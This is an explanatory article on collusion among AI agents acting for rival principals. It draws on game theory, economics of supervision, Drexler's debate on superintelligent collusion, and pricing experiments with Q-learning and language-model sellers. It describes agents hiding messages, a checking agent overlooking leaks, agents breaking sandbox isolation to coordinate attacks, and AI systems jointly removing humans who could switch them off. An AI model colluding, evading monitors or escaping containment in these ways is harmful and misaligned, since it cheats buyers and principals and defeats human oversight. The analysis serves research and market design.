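# Collusion and coalitions between AI agents that serve rival principals

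## What counts as collusion between agents of rival principals?

Collusion between AI agents is coordination that benefits the agents, or the people and organisations behind them, at the expense of someone entitled to their independence or loyalty. An agent here is an AI system, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that acts for a principal with little step-by-step supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines the principal as the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts and who ultimately answers for its actions. Principals can be rivals, such as two suppliers competing for the same contract, a buyer and a seller, or two hostile states. Economists have long studied how rival firms collude through their managers, and the same question now arises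 for AI agents because firms increasingly let software bid, price and negotiate for them.

### A procurement platform

Many buyers use reverse auctions, in which sellers bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026) describes the format as common in defence procurement. Keelvar's *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* reports that agents ran 90% of purchasing rounds on the company's own platform in the three months to July 2026, up from roughly 71% at the time of its previous white paper. That figure is a vendor's count of its own customers' rounds, and the sellers in an agent-run round may not be using agents.

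Suppose, with invented figures, that two haulage firms bid each week for the same delivery contract, each through its own agent. When they compete, each agent is equally likely to bid $100,000, $102,000, $108,000 or $110,000, whatever the other does. The buyer pays the lower bid, which averages $102,750. Now suppose the agents coordinate. In low-price weeks, one bids $100,000 and the other $102,000. In high-price weeks, one bids $108,000 and the other $110,000. The two kinds of week are equally common, and the agents take turns making the lower bid, which now averages $104,000. Each firm still wins half the contracts, and its record still contains the four bids in equal proportions. The buyer overpays by an average of $1,250 a week, but an auditor who examines either firm's record alone will find nothing wrong.

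The example adapts an argument in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), in which two firms' bidding agents run on the same underlying model and never communicate. Each agent's own bids have the same distribution under collusion as under competition, and only the dependence between the two agents' bids changes. Any check that compares one agent's bids with a competitive benchmark therefore cannot detect the collusion. The auction in that paper is a sale, so collusion harms the seller, who receives a lower winning bid on average.

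In the haulage case, the two firms are the principals. Their agents form a coalition, which is a subset of the agents on the platform that act together and divide the gain. They divide it by taking turns. We can't tell from the figures whether either firm wanted this or how the agents arrived at it.

### Who pays, and how the agents coordinate

The buyer pays for the hauliers' arrangement, and each haulier's agent has served its own firm well. This is collusion for the principals, in which the agents stay loyal and an outsider bears the cost. Reid and colleagues observe that the organisation deploying a colluding agent typically gains from it, while consumers and the integrity of the market suffer.

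The victim is different if the buyer also has an agent, which is told to get the lowest price but has a performance score that rewards quick deals. If that agent tells a haulier's agent the most the buyer would pay in order to close quickly, this is collusion against a principal. It resembles a purchasing manager taking a bribe, whereas the hauliers resemble a cartel. The two problems call for different evidence, though discussions of "colluding AI" often treat them as one. An agent that holds prices up may be following its owner's instruction to maximise profit, so its behaviour is little evidence of whether it would betray that owner. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate, describes a pattern closer to betrayal, in which some agents form a coalition, pursue a secondary goal of their own and degrade the team's shared objective.

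Collusion can also be classified by how the agents coordinate. In explicit collusion, they agree in messages that any reader can understand. In tacit collusion, they send no messages about it, and each watches what the other does and reciprocates. In steganographic collusion, they hide messages inside others that look ordinary. Reid and colleagues list word choice, the selection of topics, and the size or timing of bids as possible places to hide a message. They distinguish the three types because each needs different controls. Someone who reads the agents' messages can catch an explicit agreement, but tacit collusion leaves no messages about it to read, and steganographic messages seem innocent.

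Experiments supply examples of some of the combinations. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had language-model agents set prices in a simulated two-seller market. Under one of two prompts, the agents priced above the competitive level, though neither prompt told them to collude. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built a blackjack game in which agents are instructed to count cards together and pass the count through public signals. On the principals' side, *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* treats self-preference, the tendency of a model that grades work to favour text like its own, as a form of collusion.

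| How the agents coordinate | Outsiders pay (for the principals) | Principals pay (against the principals) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | Two hauliers' agents agree in plain messages to take alternate contracts | A buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree in plain messages to skip a price check, so that both finish early |
| Tacitly | The pricing agents in Garra's simulation hold prices above the competitive level | A buyer's agent scores tenders and favours those that its own model wrote; the buyer gets a worse supplier |
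| By hidden messages | The blackjack agents of Rose and colleagues signal the card count, and the house loses | A buyer's agent encodes the buyer's price ceiling in the wording of a routine enquiry |

The remaining cells are hypothetical, and so is the setting of the self-preference example. That example is also borderline, because the agent that wrote the favoured tender may have done nothing except write in its usual style.

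Some real events fit both columns. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rose and colleagues describe how the agents, confined to isolated environments, exploited a flaw in a package manager to build unintended and unmonitored communication channels, which they used to coordinate attacks on third parties. These agents had a single principal, not rival ones. But they attacked an outsider, and OpenAI lost the containment it was relying on.

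### Competing definitions

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) give the most formal definition of collusion in common use, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. According to Rose and colleagues, they started from three elements of the ordinary notion, which are secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense, and kept only the third. They dropped secrecy because a victim loses as much to an open pact as to a secret one, and intention because they did not want to assume that an artificial system intends anything.

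What remains is a comparison between two ways of playing the same game. Call the baseline π and the suspect behaviour π′, and write U(i, π) for the payoff that player i can expect under π. Choose at least two colluders and at least one victim, with no overlap. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if

- U(j, π′) > U(j, π) for every colluder j, and
- U(i, π′) < U(i, π) for every victim i.

It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The hauliers meet the weak test, since they earn more and the buyer pays more. The strong test is harder to meet, because in a high-price week the agent whose turn it is to lose could take the contract by bidding 107 instead of 110. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium only if something in later weeks makes undercutting unprofitable. Both tests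 also depend on the choice of π. An average price of 104 is collusive compared with honest competition, but it would look like a concession to the buyer if π were a pact that held the price at 110 every week.

Rose and colleagues reject this definition for their own work. They argue that defining collusion by payoffs brings back the question of intention, because nobody knows whether a language model has coherent preferences to put into U. The Hugging Face attack did plain harm, yet it left none of the agents worse off, and none obviously better off except by the goals OpenAI had set for the test. Fixed lists of colluders and victims also fit badly when agents change roles during a game. Finally, the formula leaves out communication, and in their view agents that don't communicate are only coordinating, not colluding.

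They therefore define collusion by the agents' actions. Two or more agents collude if they have communicated, if that communication induces each of them to take a harmful action, and if removing the communication would have prevented those actions. An external party, such as the platform's operator, decides which actions are harmful. Testing the last condition requires rerunning events without the messages, which an investigator often cannot do, so their working definition requires only a correlation between communication and harm.

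The objection about preferences is strong for the Hugging Face case but weaker for markets, because U can stand for a haulier's profit, which is recorded in its accounts, whatever goes on inside the agent. The definition by action has problems too. Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so nearly every market in which sellers see each other's prices meets that condition, and whether conduct there counts as collusion depends on the operator's list of harmful actions. Two agents that share a model and move together without ever seeing each other's bids fall outside the definition, though the buyer loses the same $1,250.

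Like much of the economics of pricing, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by the agents' strategies, meaning how they would react to each other, rather than by outcomes. Two agents that both charge high prices are colluding only if one would respond to the other's price cut with cuts deep enough to wipe out the other's gain. Two agents that overcharge because neither has learned how to compete would not count as colluding, even if they earned monopoly profits. The distinction matters less to customers, who pay high prices either way, but it matters in practice because clumsy pricing may disappear with a better model while an enforced pact may persist.

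Other definitions centre on secrecy or rules. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires agents to coordinate secretly, against the intended rules of the system's designer and in a way that harms others. Requiring secrecy would exclude a human case that Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements until the European Commission made them stop publishing such intentions. The self-preference study departs furthest from the cartel model. It counts as collusion any failure of an agent to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. This covers the disloyal purchasing agent, who need not gain anything, but also an agent that a malicious message has tricked, which is a very broad use of the word.

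### Is collusion only cooperation that someone dislikes?

Idowu and colleagues start from an even looser definition, that collusion is undesired cooperative behaviour, but this leaves open who must find it undesired. Suppose the platform's auditing agent and the buyer's agent pool their records, discover that the hauliers have been taking turns, and get the contracts annulled. Both agents gain and the hauliers lose, so by the definition of Foxabbott and colleagues, the two agents have colluded against the hauliers. Agents that can divide a task and anticipate each other on a coding project can also use the same skills in a price-fixing ring, so a developer who trains for one is to some extent training for the other. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem, and list it as open.

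The best reply is to ask what each party owed to whom. The buyer invited bids on the understanding that the bidders would prepare them separately. Human buyers sometimes get this in writing, through a "Certificate of Independent Bid Determination" in which a firm attests that it has not consulted its competitors. The auditor owed the hauliers fair treatment, but not silence. On this view, the verdict is the same whichever side gives it. A haulier may hate the auditor's cooperation with the buyer, but had no claim against it. The same question settles harder cases. An agent that reports its own firm's price-fixing to a regulator acts against its principal but does not collude, because a firm has no claim on anyone's help in breaking the law.

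This is why this section's definition refers to entitlement. The definition works well where contracts, platform rules or statutes have fixed the duties. It works less well for tacit pricing, because competition law has generally forbidden agreements between sellers rather than high prices as such, so customers have only a weak claim to rivalry that nobody promised them. The sceptic has a point about dealings between states, where the definition may fail. If the agents of two hostile governments settle a dispute at a third country's expense, the two governments and the third country will disagree about whether anyone owed that country anything.

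### Why rivalry looks like a safeguard

Market designers usually expect the principals' rivalry to prevent collusion, and the prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of why. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) explains that the two players' total benefit in this game is greatest when both cooperate, yet each has an incentive to defect. For example, two sellers might each earn 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. In a single round, each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. The low price is the competitive price, because once both sellers charge it, neither gains by changing its own price in that round. Sellers of slightly different goods can still keep a margin at the competitive price. Any price that sellers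 hold above it is supracompetitive.

Sellers usually meet more than once. In a repeated game, the same players meet over many rounds and can base each move on what happened earlier, so they can cooperate and punish each other. A player's discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much it values future profit relative to present profit. At 0.9, a profit of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes in the next round and 8.1 if it comes a round later. At 0, only the present round matters. The seller that undercuts gains 5 at once, but if its rival then drops to the low price for good, the undercutter earns 4 less in every later round. A patient seller, one with a high discount factor, gives those later losses more weight.

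Rivalry protects outsiders because colluding rivals are tempted to cheat one another. Auction designers try to preserve that temptation. Idowu and colleagues note that competition practitioners often recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then undercut its partners and win before they notice. Rivalry might also protect principals, since a firm that learned a rival's agent was disloyal would often have reason to expose it, or at least to distrust whatever that agent had offered the firm's own agent.

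Both protections assume that the agents compete in the auction as their principals do. A haulier that profits from the alternation has little reason to check whether its agent is competing. If the agents work against their principals, each firm has a strong reason to check, but Reid and colleagues point out that a firm cannot inspect the other side's agent and that each organisation keeps its logs to itself. They also expect counterparties to use the same few commercial models, so two firms that are really competing may in effect send the same bidder.

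## When would a pact between rival agents pay, and when would it hold?

A pact between rival agents benefits its members if each does better inside it than by competing. It may still collapse, because a member may do even better by breaking it, and colluders can seldom go to court over a broken promise. To last, the pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member keeps to it because of how the others would respond to a breach. Game theorists have worked out how patient, how well informed and how few the members must be for this to work. Their results predate AI agents and apply to them only to the extent that the agents consistently pursue some payoff.

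### Two agents and a threat

The simplest threat is the grim trigger, under which an agent cooperates until someone defects and then never again. Take the two sellers from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, who earn 10 each at the high price and 15 for undercutting, but let each earn 5 instead of 6 after the pact breaks down, which keeps the numbers round. Write δ for the discount factor. Colluding for good is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which sums to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting now is worth 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). After multiplying both by (1 − δ), a seller does at least as well by colluding if

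10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 5δ, which means δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5.

Each seller must meet this condition individually. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove the general version for two sellers with linear demand, and add that the threshold rises with the price the sellers aim for. When a rival charges more, an undercutter can take more customers, so a cartel that aims for a higher price needs more patient members.

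The threat is credible in the sense that once one seller charges the low price permanently, the other can do no better than charge it too. But after a breakdown both would gain by resuming the pact, and a seller that expects this has little to fear from cheating. A discount factor above 0.5 means that the sellers can sustain the high price, but it doesn't show whether they will reach it, because competing forever is also an equilibrium for patient sellers.

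The game also has to be open-ended. If both sellers know which round is the last, neither loses anything by undercutting in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end has the same effect as impatience. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-three chance each round that the game stops has an effective factor of 0.6. An expected fine of 2 a round for colluding, which a defector escapes, lowers the payoff from colluding to 8 and raises the threshold to 0.7. At an expected fine of 5, the pact no longer pays.

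An AI agent's patience depends partly on how it is configured. Keppo and colleagues specify it in the prompt, as the time horizon over which the agent should maximise profit, and describe it as a governance decision that the firm makes. This makes sense when agents collude on behalf of their principals, because the payoffs are the firms' profits. When agents collude against their principals, the payoff is whatever the agents themselves are pursuing, and no firm sets the time horizon.

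### Paying an impatient partner

If one of the sellers instead has a discount factor of 0.4, it cheats at an even split, because cheating is worth 15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 11 a round on the same scale and colluding is worth only 10. It would collude for a share of 11, which would leave its partner 9 of the pair's 20. The partner would accept 9 only if 9 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 5δ, which requires its own discount factor to be at least 0.6. In general, a seller with discount factor δ needs a share of 15 − 10δ, and two such shares fit within 20 whenever the two discount factors add up to at least 1. A pact can therefore hold with one impatient agent if the other is patient enough to accept a smaller share and has some way to pay the difference.

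This calculation keeps the payoff from defecting at 15, which assumes that the extra 1 is paid at the end of the round and only if the impatient seller has kept its price up. If the money came first, the seller could keep it and still undercut, so the payment would have to be 2.5. Payments between competitors also leave a record. The hauliers could avoid this by letting the impatient firm win eleven contracts in every twenty. In experiments with language models, Keppo and colleagues found that prices rose less when one of two sellers was impatient, but those sellers could only set prices and had no separate way to pay each other.

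### Cheating that goes unnoticed

So far, each seller has noticed at once when its rival undercuts it. In a second model, Keppo and colleagues let it notice only with probability ρ. With the payoffs used here, their threshold is 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 when a seller spots every cheat, 0.67 when it spots half, and 0.83 when it spots one in five. A seller is more tempted to cheat when its rival is less likely to notice. If two sellers are equally patient, whether the pact holds therefore depends on how often the worse-informed one detects cheating, however good the other's data.

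The model excludes false alarms, which are common in real markets. For example, a haulier may lose a week's contract to a newcomer and blame its partner. If one in ten rounds without cheating looks like a betrayal, the threshold with perfect detection of real cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.56. Under the grim trigger, the pact then lasts only ten rounds on average before a mistake ends it. Colluders can limit the punishment to a short price war, but this deters cheating less.

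The more members a ring has, the more weight each must give to future profit (a higher discount factor δ) for collusion to pay. Suppose n sellers split a profit of 20 a round equally. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole 20 for one round, and then competition cuts everyone's profit to zero. Colluding pays if 20/n ≥ 20(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. A bigger ring also has more trouble working out who cheated.

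### Three agents and a prize that any two can take

Before the members of a pact can threaten to punish anyone for breaking it, they must agree how to divide the gain, and with three or more agents that may be the harder problem. Suppose a public fund pays out 30 whenever two of three firms' agents vouch for a project, and the agents that vouch can split the money as they like. If all three take 10, two of them can drop the third and take 15 each. If A and B have 15 each, C can offer B 18 and keep 12. A then has nothing, so it can offer C 15 and keep 15 itself. That leaves B with nothing, and B can then make an offer of its own.

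No division stops the bidding. A division is safe only if every pair of agents gets at least 30 between them, since a pair with less would do better alone. Adding up the three conditions counts each agent twice, so the three agents together would need at least 45, but only 30 is available. In game theory, the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by itself is called the core, and here it is empty.

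This does little to protect the public fund, because the agents are fighting over who gets the money, and the fund loses the full 30 under each of these divisions. But at each stage some agent is left with nothing and has every reason to report the others for a small reward, which may help the fund.

Repetition can also keep a pair together. Suppose A and B share the prize every round, earning 15 each, and C offers B 18. B may expect that after one betrayal the pairs will form at random and split evenly, so that it will be in the winning pair two rounds in three and earn 10 on average. It then turns C down if 15 ≥ 18(1 − δ) + 10δ, which requires a discount factor δ of only 0.375. If the fund required all three agents to vouch, poaching could not upset any division of the prize, but each agent could block the whole scheme.

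### When one agent's job is to watch the other

Many pacts against a principal would involve a monitor. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studies a chain made up of a principal, a supervisor who gathers information, and an agent who does the work. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer tests a sample, learns roughly how many are faulty, and reports to the principal.

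If the principal can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, it can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and reduce the worker's pay as the number of faults rises. If the worker can pay the engineer in secret, the engineer understates the faults and the two share the wages that the worker would have lost. In this extreme case, the principal learns nothing and would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is less extreme if the principal can also observe another sign of quality, such as customers' complaints.

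In the version of the model that Tirole published in 1986, the principal pays the supervisor for disclosure. The worker knows whether a job is easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but not forge. A worker with an easy job wants the principal to think it is hard, because he can then meet the target with less effort for the same pay. If this is worth 10 to him, he will offer the supervisor up to 10 to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary will accept. The principal can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor at least 10 for producing the proof, because the worker can't outbid that.

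Rewarding the supervisor for proof costs the principal less than it seems to, because the supervisor will accept a lower salary in return. If proof turns up in one job out of four, the reward is worth 2.5 a job on average, and the salary can fall by nearly as much. The supervisor won't give up the full 2.5, because its income now depends on luck and it dislikes risk. The principal can also reduce what is at stake by demanding less of workers with hard jobs, because a worker with an easy job then gains less by pretending it is hard. Tirole uses this kind of reasoning to explain why organisations limit incentives and run on impersonal rules.

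Later work identifies cases where collusion is not a problem for the principal. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion costs the principal nothing extra when the supervisor monitors effort and reports hard evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) also considers deals in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor, and finds that the principal can ignore these deals if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

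A company that uses one AI agent to check another's purchases is in the principal's position. Its purchasing agent might be leaking the company's price ceiling to a supplier's agent, and the checking agent might let it pass in return for something. Tirole expects such hidden payments to be mostly favours rather than money, and argues that long relationships help to enforce them. Two AI agents could each overlook faults in the other's work, but an agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't call in a favour. The company could reward the checking agent for reporting leaks, but the reward must be something that the agent in fact pursues, such as a score in training. An agent that can fabricate evidence will also earn the reward by accusing honest colleagues.

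### What software could add

A human cartel member has to guess what its partners will do, but a program might be able to find out in advance. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which players submit programs that read each other's source code before they act. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes the best-known example, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Suppose two sellers both submit this program for a single round. The programs recognize each other as copies and keep the price high, and each seller earns 10. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival that charges the low price, and so earns 5 at most. Neither seller gains by switching, and because the result doesn't depend on patience, even sellers with a discount factor of 0 would collude.

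A pact that requires identical programs is fragile, because an extra space in one program makes the two differ, and both then defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that simulate their opponents instead, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Two programs that simulate each other could go on for ever, so Oesterheld has each program cooperate outright with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy what it does. The chain of simulations then ends after about twenty steps on average. Against a seller that always undercuts, such a program cooperates one time in twenty, so the undercutter earns 5.5 on average, less than it would have earned by cooperating.

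The theory allows uneven splits as well as even ones. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises Tennenholtz's general result that any outcome giving each player at least what it can secure alone can be an equilibrium, even in a game played once. Agents that can read each other's code can therefore enforce a pact, but they still have to bargain over its terms.

AI agents probably couldn't use any of this for now. The "source code" of a language model is billions of numbers plus a prompt, and reading the numbers doesn't reveal what the model will do. A firm also has good reason to hide its agent's instructions from competitors, and could show them one agent while running another. Conditional commitment is easier to arrange outside the model. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* mentions smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically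 once its conditions are met. Two agents could submit their bids to a short script that both can read and neither can alter. The script would bind them more tightly than a grim trigger, but it would also be a written record of the cartel.

Copying agents gives colluders only limited help. Suppose copies of one firm's agent meet copies of a rival's in ten identical markets, and cheating in one market brings punishment in all ten. A firm that means to cheat will then cheat in all ten at once, so the gain and the loss both grow tenfold and the threshold for sustaining the pact stays at 0.5. Linking markets helps only if they differ, because a pact that is stronger than it needs to be in one market can then support a weaker pact in another. Easy copying can also undermine punishment, since an agent that has cheated may return under a new name.

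How often the sales occur matters more. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.4 of this year's would break a pact over an annual contract. If the same business comes up monthly, the discount factor per round is the twelfth root of 0.4, or about 0.93, and a partner that notices only one cheat in twelve is then enough to deter cheating. Thinking faster about a yearly tender doesn't make an agent more patient. Very short rounds may also make each observation noisier and cheats harder to spot.

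### Would very capable systems collude as a matter of course?

Some researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, expect a much broader pact, in which highly capable systems cooperate against the humans who run them. They conclude that using one system to check another adds no safety. Drexler (2019) disputes this in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that a designer can readily keep question-answering systems from colluding, even if each may try to deceive. He lists conditions that disrupt collusion and argues that good engineering tends to produce them anyway.

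| Drexler's condition | How a designer can provide it | Rival principals in a market |
|---|---|---|
| Many members must join | Several systems propose answers | A tender may attract only two bidders |
| One defector can spoil the pact | Critics examine every answer | One low bid ends a price pact, but a leaked price ceiling involves only two agents |
| Members differ | Systems get different and often opposed objectives | Firms may rent the same few commercial models |
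| Communication is limited | Few channels connect the systems | Agents can see bids and often exchange messages |
| Each decision stands alone | Fixed models treat each problem afresh | The same firms meet every week and see who won |
| Members lack common knowledge | Training covers only what the task needs | An agent may guess which model its rival runs |

Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes an organisation that uses the idea. Competing models propose plans, and humans choose a plan with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents then carry out the steps, while separate systems monitor the work and report to humans.

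The premise about numbers fits the threshold of 1 − 1/n only if the members are independent and the pact needs all of them. A thousand copies of one model may amount to a single member, and two agents out of three were enough to take the public fund's money. The experimental results are also mixed. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, three language-model sellers reached higher prices than two, but collusion weakened with four and did not stabilize with five.

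A defector can spoil a deception only if humans can tell that it is being truthful. If it says a line in a proof is wrong, they can check that line. But if it forecasts trouble in ten years and nineteen other systems forecast none, it may look faulty. Tirole's point about disclosure also applies here, so the defector must gain more by speaking than the others can offer it for silence.

Drexler's opponents have a strong reply on diversity, which is that systems with different goals can still both gain by removing the humans who may switch them off. If two such systems remove the humans and toss a coin for control, each has an even chance of getting what it wants, whereas neither has any chance if it is switched off. Both therefore prefer the coin toss unless their goals are exact opposites, and giving one system the task of criticising the other doesn't make them so. But a common gain isn't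 enough to produce a pact, since both players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma defect even though both would do better by cooperating. The reply also assumes that the systems care what happens after their task is done.

Those who expect cooperation argue that very capable systems might predict one another well enough to cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return, as Tennenholtz's programs do. They would then need neither messages nor repeated meetings, so limiting both would not stop them. For two systems, the predictions wouldn't have to be very good. Suppose each cooperates if it predicts that the other will, and a cooperator whose partner undercuts it earns 2. With the payoffs used above, being a cooperator is worthwhile once predictions are right about 72% of the time. Drexler's position is stronger for larger groups. If each of nineteen systems independently predicts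 the twentieth correctly 95% of the time, all nineteen are right only 38% of the time, which is a poor basis for a conspiracy that one mistake can expose. But the predictions might not be independent, since systems with similar training might make the same predictions and the same mistakes.

Limits on communication and knowledge are hard to maintain in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation. They had a single principal, however, so the attack doesn't show what effect diversity would have. Language models learn from a large share of the public internet, which includes discussions of how AI systems might collude. Many of today's agents also work on long tasks and remember what they did earlier, so their decisions are no longer independent of one another.

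Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of systems that do collude don't refute him. His opponents would have to show that every arrangement fails. They haven't, because their argument rests on the conjecture that the systems would reach a mutual understanding. Drexler has the better case when a single organisation picks its systems and controls what they see, though a designer who relied on isolation alone would be taking a large risk. Agents of rival principals meet under different conditions. A buyer can change the rules of its tender, but it can't choose the bidders' models, give them opposed objectives or erase their memory of earlier auctions.

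## Do the pricing agents of competing firms collude without talking?

In simulated markets, competing firms' pricing agents often settle on high prices without exchanging messages. The agents in these experiments act in their firms' interests, and customers pay the higher prices. Researchers disagree about whether the high prices persist when sellers use different systems, and about whether the agents are enforcing high prices on each other or only pricing badly.

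### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use a Bertrand game, in which all sellers post a price at the same moment and buyers then choose. The usual version comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*. Each product costs 1 to make. If seller i charges pᵢ, the share of potential customers who buy from it is

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [1 + the sum of exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) over all sellers j].

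The 1 in the denominator stands for the customers who buy nothing. A seller that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals and from this group, but because the products differ slightly, it never wins them all.

With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47. At that price, 94 of every 100 potential customers buy, and each seller earns about 22. A single firm that owned both products would charge the monopoly price of 1.92. Only 73 customers would buy, but each product would earn about 34. If two separate firms both charge 1.92, either can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41 in that round, while the other earns 20. Under a grim trigger strategy, a price cut is punished with competitive pricing in every later round. A discount factor of about 0.39 is then enough to make the cut unprofitable, so even fairly impatient firms could sustain the monopoly price.

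Some researchers report the percentage by which the final price exceeds the competitive price. For two sellers, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price. Others report the share of the extra profit from monopoly that the sellers capture, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. When sellers raise the price above the monopoly price, the first measure keeps rising but the second falls, because profit falls.

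### Q-learning programs and petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs play this game. A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets. It keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, tries prices, and adjusts the scores according to the profit that follows. The two programs learned to price above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price over several rounds. Nobody had programmed this pattern, which matches what the theory of repeated games predicts for a self-enforcing pact.

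Sceptics doubted that firms would ever use such programs. Keppo and colleagues followed the same training procedure for some of their tests, and counted a Q-learner as trained only once its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than eleven years for those rounds alone.

Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied in *Algorithmic pricing and competition*. Margins rose where all the competitors in a local market adopted pricing software, but not where only one of two rivals did. If the software had just been better at reading demand, a lone adopter should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the programs' effect on each other mattered. We can't tell from margins whether the programs were punishing price cuts or had only stopped making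 them.

### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no training in a particular market, because its training data already includes a lot of text about markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the Q-learners with two copies of GPT-4, each working for one firm. In every round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise the firm's long-run profit. It was not given the demand equation, and its instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that its competitor was also a program.

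The researchers tried two wordings. One repeated the point about profit, and the other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. They ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each wording. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the profit wording brought the sellers close to monopoly profits. Agents given the profit wording also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the difference did not come from what the agents knew.

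The agents may have set high prices to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound their markets to early rounds, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 replays, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Each replay also wiped the agent's other notes, which might have changed its price by itself. But sentences about undercutting, planted in the same way, lowered prices, so the effect is probably real, though small next to a monopoly margin of 0.92. The replays covered rounds 2 to 13, so they are better evidence of how agents arrive at a high price than of what keeps them there.

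A second analysis found that agents tended to follow their rival's last price, up or down, and that the response faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues read this as reward and punishment. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because competing sellers do much the same. When a rival cuts its price, a seller can usually make the most profit in the current round by lowering its own price too.

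Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. In Garra's version with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of the markets with the profit wording ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the wording about undercutting, the average price fell below the competitive level. The consultancy Keystone tested GPT-4o and o3-mini over longer runs and saw no sustained tacit collusion. Its o3-mini agents needed 500 to 700 rounds to reach the competitive price, longer than the entire original experiment, so some of the high prices in 300-round markets may come from agents that were still lowering their prices. But those tests were small, and Fish and colleagues report that their finding holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4.

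### When the sellers are not alike

Two copies of one model with the same instructions are convenient to test, but few markets look like that. Keppo and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Their basic agent was a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A patient agent's prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95, and a myopic agent's gave 0. Each game ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if they never did. Each row of the table averages ten games.

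| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | never |
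| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | never |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | never |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the final round.

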